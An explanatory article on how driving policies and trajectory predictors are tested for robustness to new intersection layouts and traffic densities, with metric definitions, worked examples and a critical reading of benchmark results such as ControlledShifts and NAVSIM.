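# Testing the robustness of driving policies across intersection layouts and traffic densities

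## What is tested and how

A driving policy is a model that takes in what a vehicle observes, such as camera images or the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and outputs steering and acceleration, or a path for the next few seconds. Developers train these models on recorded or simulated driving from particular intersections with particular amounts of traffic. To test robustness, they run the trained model at an intersection with a different layout, or in lighter or heavier traffic, and measure how much worse it performs.

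Intersections get this attention because so many people die at them. They account for roughly a quarter of road deaths and half of road injuries in the United States, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*. In 2022, the latest year in its table, 12,036 of 42,514 road deaths occurred at intersections, including crashes at driveways. Total deaths fell to 39,254 in 2024, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), which gives no figure for intersections. In Texas, the state transport department (TxDOT) counted 1,050 deaths in or related to intersections that year, about a quarter of the state's total.

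### A left turn across oncoming traffic

One example manoeuvre is a left turn at a four-leg intersection in a country that drives on the right. The ego vehicle (the vehicle that the tested model controls, or whose path it predicts) has a green light but no green arrow, so oncoming cars have priority. It rolls forward, waits for a gap, crosses the oncoming lane and leaves by the road on the left. In this example, the crossing is assumed to take 4 seconds from a standstill.

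Adding a second oncoming lane gives the ego vehicle about 3.5 metres more to cross, which takes another 0.7 seconds at 5 metres per second. The vehicle also needs a gap in both lanes at once, and a car in the nearer lane can hide one in the farther lane. If the exit road is skewed, leaving at 60° or 120° instead of 90°, the turn's length and curvature change, and so does the point where the ego vehicle's path crosses the oncoming one. A vehicle that turns with the radius suited to a right angle then ends up off the road.

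Increasing traffic density shortens the gaps between vehicles without changing the road layout. Density is the number of vehicles per length of road, and flow, the number passing a point per hour, is density times mean speed. Ten oncoming vehicles per kilometre at 50 km/h produce a flow of 500 per hour, or one vehicle every 7.2 seconds on average. Twenty per kilometre at 45 km/h produce 900 per hour, or one every 4 seconds on average, so most gaps are too short for a 4-second crossing with any margin. The ego vehicle then has to wait longer, accept a tighter gap or rely on an oncoming driver to slow down.

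A tester can easily change the traffic when trying to change only the layout. If the tester adds a second oncoming lane and keeps ten vehicles per kilometre *in each lane*, the oncoming flow also doubles. If the model then fails, the tester cannot determine from that result alone which change was responsible.

Three kinds of model can be tested on this turn. A trajectory predictor uses road users' past motion, and usually a map, to forecast where they will go, such as whether an oncoming car will be at the crossing point in three seconds or will turn off first. A planner produces the path that the ego vehicle should follow, and a separate controller converts the path into steering and braking. The third kind outputs steering and acceleration directly. The term "driving policy" covers both planners and this third kind. A policy's mistake can put the car in front of another one, whereas a bad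 forecast does no harm unless a planner acts on it.

### From a scene to a test run

ISO 34501, *Road vehicles* (2022), defines the vocabulary for describing such tests. A scene is a snapshot of all the entities present, including the ego vehicle, the other road users and the static surroundings, together with the relationships between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, usually including the ego vehicle and its interactions. Scenery is whatever stays unchanged throughout a scenario. In the left turn, lanes and kerbs are scenery, but a traffic light that changes during the turn is not. Intersection layout is therefore mostly part of the scenery, while traffic density concerns the entities that move.

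A safety analyst wants to discuss a scenario in words, and a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, answered these conflicting needs with three levels of description:

- A **functional scenario** is a description in words: the ego vehicle turns left on green at a four-leg intersection while cars approach from the opposite side.
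- A **logical scenario** replaces the words with variables and ranges: one or two oncoming lanes, an exit angle of 60° to 120°, 5 to 25 oncoming vehicles per kilometre, speeds of 30 to 60 km/h.
- A **concrete scenario** picks one value from each range: two lanes, 75°, 18 vehicles per kilometre, 46 km/h, and a starting position for every car.

Engineers can pick the values systematically, but Menzel and colleagues noted that systematic methods do not determine how much testing is needed for meaningful coverage. The word "concrete" has also caused confusion. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios with concrete attributes from those whose trajectories are also concrete. The difference matters when other cars can respond to the ego vehicle, because fixed starting values then no longer determine every car's path.

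The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer designs an automated vehicle to operate, including road type, location, weather, time of day and traffic. The meaning of a failed test depends on this domain. A failure at a skewed intersection is a defect in the driving if the domain includes such intersections. If it excludes them, the vehicle should not have been driving itself there, and the test should check whether it recognises that limit. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain, including roadway characteristics and traffic context, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, so the description should cover both intersection layout and traffic density.

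### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the model receives part of a recording, and the tester compares the model's output with what happened next. The output does not change the scene. For example, if the recorded driver waited at a left turn but the model's plan was to pull out in front of a car, the next frame would still show the ego vehicle waiting.

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the ego vehicle, so its earlier choices affect the situations it faces next. The other cars may replay a recording, in which case an oncoming car will drive into an ego vehicle that blocks it, or they may be reactive and brake. The choice between replayed and reactive traffic, and how well the simulated drivers imitate real ones, can change the result considerably.

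Much current evaluation falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, the model plans 4 seconds of driving from a recorded frame. The benchmark then checks the plan against rules about collisions, staying on the road and making progress, while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with reactive traffic. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of test persist for a practical reason: closed-loop tests take hours per model and their results vary from run to run, while open-loop tests are fast and almost perfectly repeatable.

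### Measures of error and safety

The standard measures for predictors compare a predicted path with the recorded one. Let d₁, d₂, …, d_T be the distances between the two at successive moments. Average displacement error (ADE) is their mean and final displacement error (FDE) is the last of them:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T  FDE = d_T

If a forecast for the oncoming car is off by 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 metres after one, two and three seconds, its average displacement error (ADE) is 1.5 metres and its final displacement error (FDE) is 3.0 metres. Planning papers such as *PrismAD* (2026) often report the average distance as "L2 error".

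The future is uncertain, so many predictors give K paths for each road user. The minimum errors, minADE and minFDE, count only the best of these paths. For example, if a predictor gives three paths for an oncoming car (straight, right and left), with ADEs of 1.5, 6 and 5 metres and FDEs of 3, 14 and 12 metres, then minADE is 1.5 metres and minFDE is 3 metres. A predictor can get low minimum errors by spreading its paths widely, but this is of limited use to a planner that has to choose which path to act on.

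Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K predicted paths ends within a set distance of the true endpoint, often 2 metres by convention. The forecast above has a minFDE of 3 metres, so it is a miss at that threshold.

Collision rate is the share of runs in which the ego vehicle hits something, so 3 collisions in 50 left turns give a rate of 6%. The term covers two different measurements. On open-loop data, *PrismAD* checks whether the planned path would run into the surrounding agents, while in closed loop it counts the trials that end in a collision. Some benchmarks exclude crashes that were the other vehicle's fault.

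Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles collide if both keep their current speed and direction. If the ego vehicle has stopped across the oncoming lane and a car 42 metres away is approaching at 14 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the ego vehicle is still moving and will clear the lane in 2 seconds, the vehicles will not collide and the time to collision is infinite, even though most passengers would find the one-second margin frighteningly small. It therefore helps to report this margin as well when paths cross.

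Route progress is the share of the intended route that the ego vehicle covers. If the vehicle stops for good after 90 metres of a 120-metre route, progress is 75%. This measure identifies policies that avoid collisions by never turning. It only works properly in closed-loop testing. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, points out that the recording fixes the vehicle's progress in open-loop replay, so replay cannot show whether a policy trades progress against safety.

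Benchmarks often combine several measures into one number. For each route, Bench2Drive's Driving Score multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, and then averages over routes. An ego vehicle that completes a left-turn route but hits an oncoming car scores 100 × 0.60 = 60, while one that stops safely three quarters of the way along scores 75.

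### Why a low displacement error does not mean safe driving

Displacement error measures how far a plan is from one driver's choice. It doesn't account for where the other cars are or whether another choice would have been as good. In one recording of the ego vehicle waiting at the edge of the oncoming lane, the driver held still for four seconds while a car passed. A plan that creeps forward by 0.25 metres each second has a low ADE of about 0.6 metres and a low FDE of 1 metre, but it may put the front bumper in the path of that car. In a second recording, the driver took a gap and was 2, 6, 12 and 18 metres away after successive seconds. A plan that waits for the next gap is safe, but it has an ADE of 9.5 metres and an FDE of 18 metres.

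Results for real models support this. Wang and colleagues collected published figures for seven driving models, using L2 error for open loop and Driving Score for closed loop. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst Driving Score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best score, 65.89. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43), but recalculating it from the seven printed pairs gives about −0.14. Seven models are too few to establish a correlation of either size. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a small network given only the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration could match the best open-loop errors on nuScenes, a standard dataset.

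Rule-based open-loop scores do better. NAVSIM's score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Across eight models Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 with Driving Score. The exceptions are instructive. SafeDrive came third of the eight in NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, which the paper puts down to caution: the model drives safely but too slowly. The formula does allow for this, since a plan that makes no progress at all can still get 7/12, or 0.58. But the explanation fits the paper's own figures only partly, because two of the models that overtook SafeDrive had lower progress scores in NAVSIM than it did.

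A good ranking also gives little evidence of whether any of the models can make a turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) examined only turns. Four released models produced successful plans on 86 to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. In three closed-loop simulators reconstructed from real recordings, the same models passed only 9 to 68% of turns, even though the passing rule was more lenient.

The main reason seems to be drift. Open-loop tests start every plan from a position that a human driver reached, and a model driving by itself soon leaves those positions. For one of the models, the planned point two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3% of frames inside intersections when the car stood where the human had been, and in 12% when the model drove on from its own positions. Small errors can cause failures. Rotating the car by 4° towards each model's weak side at the entry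 to the intersection made three models fail a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting the plans for the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while the same correction with a random sign fixed 3 of 71.

Some of the drop from NAVSIM may come from the simulators, since one model, WA-JEPA, passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. However, Gao and colleagues checked for rendering faults and slow replanning and found that neither accounted for the failures. Collision rate alone would not have exposed the problem, because in nine of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle. Most often it left the road or struck something beside it.

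## What robustness means and how it is scored

The measures described so far score a model in one set of conditions. Robustness concerns how the score changes when the conditions change, so a definition must first specify the conditions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, write R(π, c) for the average performance of a policy π in a set of conditions, or context, c. For the left turn across oncoming traffic, a context might be an intersection with four legs, an exit road at 75°, two oncoming lanes and 18 oncoming vehicles per kilometre. R could then be the share of turns that the ego vehicle completes without a collision.

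A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task with repeated choices, consists of the possible states, the actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, and a reward. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the underlying idea of a context that selects one such process from a family and stays the same until the run ends. Its main example was a website visitor's age or location, which influences the visitor's behaviour but doesn't change during the visit.

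Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to testing. The tester allows some contexts in training, chooses a set of contexts for testing, and averages performance over the test contexts according to their probabilities p(c):

R(π) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c)

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation for intersections, with layout and traffic flow as parts of the context. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), "context" instead means what the agent observes at each step, which changes many times during a run.

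A context with a density of 18 vehicles per kilometre doesn't determine where each car starts, and one arrangement may contain an easy gap that another lacks. R(π, c) is an average over these arrangements, so a tester has to estimate it from many runs in the same context. If the traffic is reactive, the density in the context also has to be one that the tester sets, such as the density at the start, because the later density depends partly on the policy. For example, an ego vehicle that hesitates in the middle of the intersection creates a queue, which changes the density a minute later.

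### Natural shifts, attacks and ordinary generalization

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) proposes a definition of robustness with four parts: what should stay stable (the target), what changes (the modifier), how far it changes (the domain) and how much the target may move (the tolerance). For the left turn, the target could be the share of successful turns, the modifier the exit angle, the domain 60° to 90°, and the tolerance 5 percentage points from the result at 90°. A policy that succeeds in 96% of turns at 90°, 93% at 75° and 87% at 60° fails this test because its success rate at 60° is 9 points lower than at 90°. It would pass if the domain were 75° to 90°.

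Taken literally, the definition counts a policy as perfectly robust even if it fails every turn at every angle. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this by assuming that the model already generalizes under its training conditions.

Researchers use "robustness" to mean tolerance of at least three kinds of change. One kind is natural shifts, which arise in ordinary driving, such as a skewed intersection, an extra lane or rush-hour traffic. Tests across layouts and densities measure robustness to these shifts. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) uses "natural robustness" more narrowly, to mean tolerance of changes to a road user's recorded path that remain physically possible and resemble normal driving. It discusses poor performance in new environments under the heading of overfitting.

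Adversarial robustness is resistance to changes chosen to make the model fail. In trajectory prediction, the attacker usually makes small changes to another car's past positions, searching for those that move the forecast furthest from the path the car then takes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on three models and three datasets and increased the prediction error by more than 150%. At the left turn, an oncoming driver could follow such a path to make the ego vehicle predict that the oncoming car will turn off before the crossing point.

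Part of such an increase may come from the attack itself. According to *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), existing methods can alter a car's past trajectory so much that the car has to make a different manoeuvre from the one in the recording. If the altered path commits the car to turning off, a forecast that it will turn off is correct, but it counts as an error because it is compared with the recorded future, which is no longer possible.

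Generalization within the training distribution is the easiest of the three. The tester splits the recordings at random, so the test scenes are new but of the same kinds as the training scenes, in roughly the same proportions. A model that passes has done more than memorize its training scenes, but the recordings may not include any skewed intersections.

Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or adversarial alterations, often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. With adversarial training, accuracy did fall less than usual under one natural change, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. But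 for a common architecture, accuracy on the shifted frames of one dataset was on average 8.5 points lower with such interventions than without them. Driving models may behave differently from image classifiers, but a good result against attacks still shouldn't count as evidence that a policy can handle an unfamiliar intersection.

### Four summaries that can disagree

Even for natural shifts alone, R(π, c) gives a grid of results, with one cell for each combination of layout and density. Testers usually want a single number, and how they reduce the grid to one can decide which policy ranks first. The table below is a constructed example with four policies, all trained on right-angled intersections in light and heavy traffic. The tester adds skewed intersections, which were not in the training data. The entries are percentages of successful left turns, and the figures in brackets are exposure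 weights, the share of real driving that falls in each cell.

| Policy | Right angle, light (60%) | Right angle, heavy (25%) | Skewed, light (10%) | Skewed, heavy (5%) | Weighted mean | Worst cell | Drop | Unseen level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 94 | 80 | 60 | **93.3** | 60 | 26 | 70 |
| B | 92 | 88 | 90 | 66 | 89.5 | 66 | 12 | **78** |
| C | 88 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 84.3 | **74** | 8 | 76 |
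| D | 70 | 66 | 70 | 62 | 68.6 | 62 | **2** | 66 |

The unseen level is the unweighted average of the two unseen cells, and the drop is the unweighted average of the two seen cells minus the unseen level. Each policy scores best on one summary measure. Policy A has the best weighted mean because it is nearly faultless in the most common conditions, although it fails 40% of turns at a busy skewed intersection. Policy D has almost no drop, but it performs poorly on both seen and unseen cells.

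The weighted mean is the natural choice for estimating how a policy will do in a particular city. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a related task, the control of traffic lights. They weighted 164 intersections in Salt Lake City by how often each kind occurs there, and measured vehicles' average delay relative to a simple controller with fixed timings. Their results show how misleading a single test site can be. IPPO, a learning method, had a relative delay of 0.84 at a single intersection in Ingolstadt, better than the simple controller. Across the Salt Lake City intersections, its relative delay was 1.7, the worst of six methods, and two conventional controllers beat all four learning methods. Jayawardana and colleagues trained a separate model for every intersection, so their results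 are about training methods and don't show what happens when one policy moves from intersection to intersection.

*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) scores a policy by its average reward over a range of contexts, using equal weights rather than weights from real traffic. The range includes some training contexts, so the score mixes performance on seen and unseen contexts.

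The worst cell suits someone who worries about rare but dangerous conditions. Hallak and colleagues suggested optimising the worst case when a run is too short for the policy to work out which context it is in, and a four-second turn fits that description. However, the worst cell depends on how finely the tester divides the conditions. Splitting "heavy" into "heavy" and "very heavy" can lower policy C's minimum of 74 without any change in the policy.

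There is less agreement on whether to prefer the drop or the unseen level. Taori and colleagues describe one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, even though the second is more accurate on the shifted images. Kirk and colleagues see practical value in the drop because benchmark tasks are often very unlike the eventual use, and an algorithm whose performance changes little between training and test contexts may behave more predictably in a new setting. But they note that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a drop of zero, and that the unseen contexts may be easier, which would also reduce the drop. They recommend test performance as the main measure, with the drop as a supplement, for example to separate algorithms that do about equally well in the test.

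That seems right for driving. A policy that has always driven badly is just as dangerous as one that has recently become worse. The drop in performance is more useful for diagnosis, since a large drop suggests that the training data lacked something.

Taori and colleagues also proposed a measure that lies between the two. They fitted a curve through 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy after the shift from accuracy before it, and gave a model credit only for what it achieved beyond the prediction:

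effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the curve predicts

Most apparent gains in robustness turned out to be ordinary gains in accuracy. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but not always. But the method needs far more models than the seven that Wang and colleagues compared.

All of these numbers come from task performance. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* raises a more basic objection, that this practice lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes an alternative measure derived from a theory of model validation. The objection has limited force for a vehicle, because task performance includes the collisions that the test is supposed to prevent.

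### The ControlledShifts scores

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) combined level and drop in a scoring scheme for trajectory predictors. They re-split about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, so that the test set contains kinds of scenes that are rare or absent in training.

Two functions determine each split. The characterization function, also written c but unrelated to the context above, turns a scenario into a description, such as a count of cars or a summary of the road map. The splitting function f then assigns the scenario to the seen or unseen part according to that description:

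c: scenario → description  f: description → seen or unseen

To test the left turn in heavy traffic, c could count oncoming cars and f could withhold the 15% of scenarios with the most oncoming cars. Navarro and colleagues built three benchmarks this way. BackgroundAgents withholds scenes with many road users that have no influence on the ego vehicle, EgoSafeShift withholds scenes that score high for potential danger to the ego vehicle, and Environments withholds unusual road layouts. A fourth split, Uniform, is random. Each split uses 70% of the scenarios for training, 15% for validation on seen conditions and 15% for testing.

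Four of the five models are published networks: AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR. The fifth, Naive, is a small network that receives only the ego vehicle's past path, with no map or data on other road users. Navarro and colleagues use five error measures: minADE and minFDE over six predicted paths, miss rate, Brier-FDE and collision rate. Brier-FDE adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the model's confidence in the path. Collision rate is the share of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

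The basic quantity is the split ratio, the reference model's error divided by the tested model's error on the same split:

ρ = error of the reference / error of the tested model

A ratio above 1 means that the tested model did better than the reference. For **quality**, the reference is Naive on the same benchmark. For **stability**, it is the tested model's own result in the Uniform setting. The scheme takes the geometric mean of the seen and unseen ratios for each measure, then averages over the five measures:

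benchmark score = average over measures of √(ρ_seen × ρ_unseen)

The unified score is the average of the benchmark scores over the three shifted benchmarks. The geometric mean of the ratios on seen and unseen scenes penalises imbalance only mildly. For example, ratios of 1.2 on seen scenes and 0.8 on unseen ones give 0.98, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.

Wayformer's minFDE in Environments was 2.717 metres on seen scenes and 2.934 on unseen ones. Naive's was 8.042 and 7.676. Wayformer's quality on this measure is therefore

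√(8.042/2.717 × 7.676/2.934) = √(2.960 × 2.616) = 2.78

so its error was a little over a third of Naive's. MTR's minFDE was 3.316 and 3.323 metres in the Uniform setting, and 3.240 and 3.486 in Environments. Its stability on this measure is

√(3.316/3.240 × 3.323/3.486) = √(1.023 × 0.953) = 0.988

MTR's error was 7.6% higher on unseen scenes than on seen ones, a larger effect than one would expect from a stability score so close to 1. The score is that high because MTR did slightly better on seen scenes than it had in the Uniform setting, and the geometric mean lets this gain offset part of the loss. Stability is therefore a different quantity from the drop in the constructed table.

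The next table gives unified scores, calculated from the paper's benchmark scores, with each model's size and its test results on the random split.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Quality | Stability | minFDE, Uniform (m) | Collision rate, Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 10.69 | 4.6% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 2.28 | 0.84 | 2.50 | 1.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 4.33 | 6.9% |
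| Wayformer | 15.1 | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.33 | 6.1% |
| MTR | 27.2 | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.32 | 5.6% |

Navarro and colleagues report that the quality and stability rankings are nearly the reverse of each other. Wayformer and AutoBot rank highest in quality and lowest in stability, while Naive ranks last in quality and first in stability. Under the formulas, a model could in principle lead on both.

Their other main finding is that the three largest models have higher collision rates than Naive despite far lower displacement errors, in all four settings and on both seen and unseen scenes. Navarro and colleagues conclude that high-capacity models mainly improve the shape of the predicted path, without similar gains in safety. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that a forecast ten metres off will often put the car somewhere empty, where it can't hit anyone. A low collision rate in an open-loop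 test is therefore weak evidence of safe prediction when the displacement error is large.

### How much the scores depend on the scheme

Model size explains less than the finding suggests, because AutoBot has a lower minFDE than MTR in every setting with about one eighteenth of the parameters. Navarro and colleagues lacked the computing power to run MTR with its full 60 million parameters, so they cut it to 27.2 million. They trained on roughly 31,500 scenarios, which may be too few for the larger networks. The results could change with the models at full size.

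Forecast errors normally grow with time, so the average error along a path should be well below the final error. On the random split, the average is 35 to 38% of the final error for the other four models, but AutoBot's average is 2.45 metres and its final error is 2.50. In EgoSafeShift, AutoBot's average is larger than its final error. This could mean that AutoBot's intermediate positions are wrong or that the evaluation mishandles them. Either problem might also affect its collision rate, which depends on the whole path.

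The overall score averages five measures as ratios, so a given percentage difference in collision rate counts as much as the same percentage difference in a displacement measure. In Environments, AutoBot leads Wayformer in quality by 2.10 to 2.02, but Wayformer leads by 2.30 to 1.94 when collision rate is left out. In the same benchmark, all three of MTR's displacement measures got worse under the shift, but its collision rate fell enough to bring its overall stability to 1.009, which counts as a slight improvement. Collision rate can also worsen more than displacement error. In EgoSafeShift, minFDE rose by 11% on average from seen to unseen scenes, while collision rate rose by 26%.

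The choice of reference affects the ranking as well as the scale. A reference with large displacement errors, such as Naive, produces large displacement ratios, which then dominate the average. If MTR replaces Naive, AutoBot overtakes Wayformer in unified quality, with about 1.21 against 1.17. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a reference is difficult. They considered a constant-velocity model, which is easier to interpret, but thought it too weak for informative comparisons. Also using the geometric mean across measures and benchmarks would solve part of the problem, because the ranking would then be the same for any reference, with Wayformer first.

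The most serious weakness is that Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark. They write that all reported differences are therefore attributable to the shift, but with a single run, nobody can separate the effect of the shift from luck in training. For example, Naive's minFDE is about 10.6 metres in the Uniform setting and about 8 metres in Environments, on both seen and unseen scenes. The two splits divide the same 45,000 scenarios, so if the validation scenes are representative, equally good models should have roughly the same error over the whole collection in both settings. The difference of about a quarter probably comes from the training run, although the different selection of training scenes may have contributed.

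Quality is measured relative to Naive, so Naive's low errors in Environments reduce every other model's quality there. With Naive's Uniform errors in the formula, Wayformer's quality in Environments would have been 3.76 instead of 2.78. The same low errors give Naive a stability of 1.19 in Environments, compared with 0.95 in each of the other two benchmarks. The near-inverse rankings of quality and stability depend on this result. Their rank correlation is −0.8 across all three benchmarks, but without Environments, Naive falls from first to fourth in stability and the correlation becomes +0.6.

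## Intersection layout and trajectory prediction at new sites

The Environments split in *ControlledShifts* withholds unusual road maps, so it needs a rule for which maps count as unusual. Every test on new layouts needs such a rule, and the rule depends on how the tester describes a layout.

### Describing a layout

The quickest way to describe an intersection layout is by type, such as T-junction, four-way intersection or roundabout. INTERACTION, a public collection of drone recordings from several countries, labels its sites as intersections, roundabouts and highway merges. Layouts of the same type can differ greatly. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows a predictor at a roundabout much smaller than most of those in its training data. The predictor identified only the path to the nearest exit.

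A list of parameters is more precise: the number of legs, the angles between them, the lanes on each approach, the permitted turns and the type of control. But three leg counts, four angles, three lane counts and three kinds of control already give 108 layouts, and a typical dataset will contain few of them. The list also leaves out whatever the tester didn't think of, such as a hedge that hides oncoming cars.

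Road engineers often count conflict points, the places where the paths of two permitted movements cross, merge or diverge. The standard counts assume one lane in each direction and no banned turns:

| Layout | Crossing | Merging | Diverging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Four-way intersection | 16 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Single-lane roundabout, four legs | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

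At the four-way intersection, straight-ahead paths cross one another at 4 of the 16 crossing points. Each of the four left turns crosses two straight-ahead paths, which accounts for 8 more, and left turns from neighbouring legs cross at the other 4. The ego vehicle's left turn passes through four of the 16 points. If the cross street has a red light, only the point where the ego vehicle crosses the oncoming lane still has moving traffic. At a roundabout, the ego vehicle makes the same trip without crossing another path, because it merges into the circle and later leaves it.

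The number of conflict points therefore gives some indication of the kind of interaction a predictor has to forecast, but it doesn't account for signals, angles or traffic. For example, a skewed four-way intersection has 32 conflict points, the same number as a right-angled one.

The fourth option is to treat the map as a graph, with points on the road as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and to summarize the graph in numbers. Navarro and colleagues used a descriptor called NetLSD. It is based on an imaginary experiment in which each node starts with one unit of heat, which then spreads along the edges. The heat trace h(t) measures how much heat is still where it started at time t:

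h(t) = e^(−tλ₁) + e^(−tλ₂) + … + e^(−tλₙ)

The λ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are connected. h reflects each node's immediate surroundings at short times and the graph's overall shape at long times. A crossroads with one central node and four arms has the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. A straight corridor of five nodes has 0, 0.29, 1, 1.71 and 2. At t = 5 the heat trace is 1.02 for the crossroads and 1.24 for the corridor, because heat takes longer to spread along a line.

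NetLSD needs no labels and works on any map, but different maps can have the same heat trace. For example, the crossroads has the same eigenvalues as a graph in which three separate roads join the same two junctions, with one node halfway along each road. Unless the edges carry lengths and angles, a 60° intersection also has the same heat trace as a 90° one. NetLSD also leaves out signals and priority rules.

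### Keeping layouts out of the training data

A tester can withhold layouts by site, by type or by cluster. Withholding by site puts every recording from a particular intersection in the test set. Withholding by type removes, for example, all roundabouts from training. To withhold by cluster, the tester computes a descriptor for every map, groups similar maps and withholds whole groups.

A random split doesn't test how well a model predicts trajectories at new intersections, because the same intersections appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset has 250 recordings from each of four intersections, and the tester randomly picks 15% of the 1,000 recordings for testing. Each intersection then contributes about 37 recordings to the test set and about 213 to the training set. A model can learn where drivers stop at each intersection, which exit most of them take and how the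 lane bends, which helps it in the test but not at other intersections.

The leak is worse if the tester splits samples rather than recordings. *Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information* (Quintanar et al., 2021) cuts each vehicle's path into windows of 20 positions, moving the window one step at a time. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 positions, so splitting them at random would put near-copies in both the training and test sets.

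Researchers split even the same dataset into training and test data in different ways. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), who present *STEP*, a software platform for comparing trajectory predictors, list the methods used for drone datasets: splitting at random, cross-validating over the whole dataset, taking a fraction of the recordings from every location, and leaving one location out. Only the last keeps training and test sites separate, so error figures for one dataset may not be comparable between papers.

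Each way of withholding layouts has a weakness. Drone datasets often have few sites (four in the version of inD that Quintanar and colleagues used, three in rounD), so one unusual intersection can determine the result of a site split. Withholding an intersection type changes many things at once, including speeds and priority rules. Withholding clusters avoids the need for human labels, but two recordings from one site may end up in different clusters, and the tester may not know in advance what distinguishes the withheld maps.

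### The Environments benchmark

Environments is a cluster split. Navarro and colleagues computed a NetLSD descriptor for each map and sorted the maps into 10 clusters. They then ranked the clusters by silhouette score, which for a single map is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other maps in its cluster and b the average distance to the maps in the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. The clusters with the highest scores became the test set, because their maps resemble one another and differ from everything else.

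This rule selected mostly straight roads. The training maps include dense multi-lane intersections, wide avenues and parking areas, while Navarro and colleagues describe the withheld maps as sparse, with long parallel corridors and few crossing points. Environments therefore measures transfer from complicated layouts to simple ones. A developer worried about left turns at skewed intersections would want a test closer to the reverse, from simple layouts to complicated ones.

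Errors still rose on the unseen maps. The table gives minFDE (the final error of the best of six predicted paths) in metres, and the change in each measure from seen to unseen maps.

| Model | minFDE, seen | minFDE, unseen | Change in minFDE | Change in minADE | Change in miss rate | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8.04 | 7.68 | −4.6% | +0.4% | +6.7% | −7.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.53 | 3.46 | +36.6% | +18.0% | +10.7% | −2.1% |
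| SceneTransformer | 3.88 | 4.56 | +17.5% | +25.5% | +8.0% | −9.5% |
| Wayformer | 2.72 | 2.93 | +8.0% | +10.2% | +9.5% | −0.1% |
| MTR | 3.24 | 3.49 | +7.6% | +9.6% | +7.7% | −7.9% |

On the random split, no model's minFDE changed by more than 1.3% between validation and test, so most of these increases are too large to be sampling noise. AutoBot's 37% increase deserves the most caution because it comes from a single training run, and AutoBot's results varied widely when Schumann and colleagues trained models nine times on different parts of another dataset. Wayformer's results hardly varied in that experiment.

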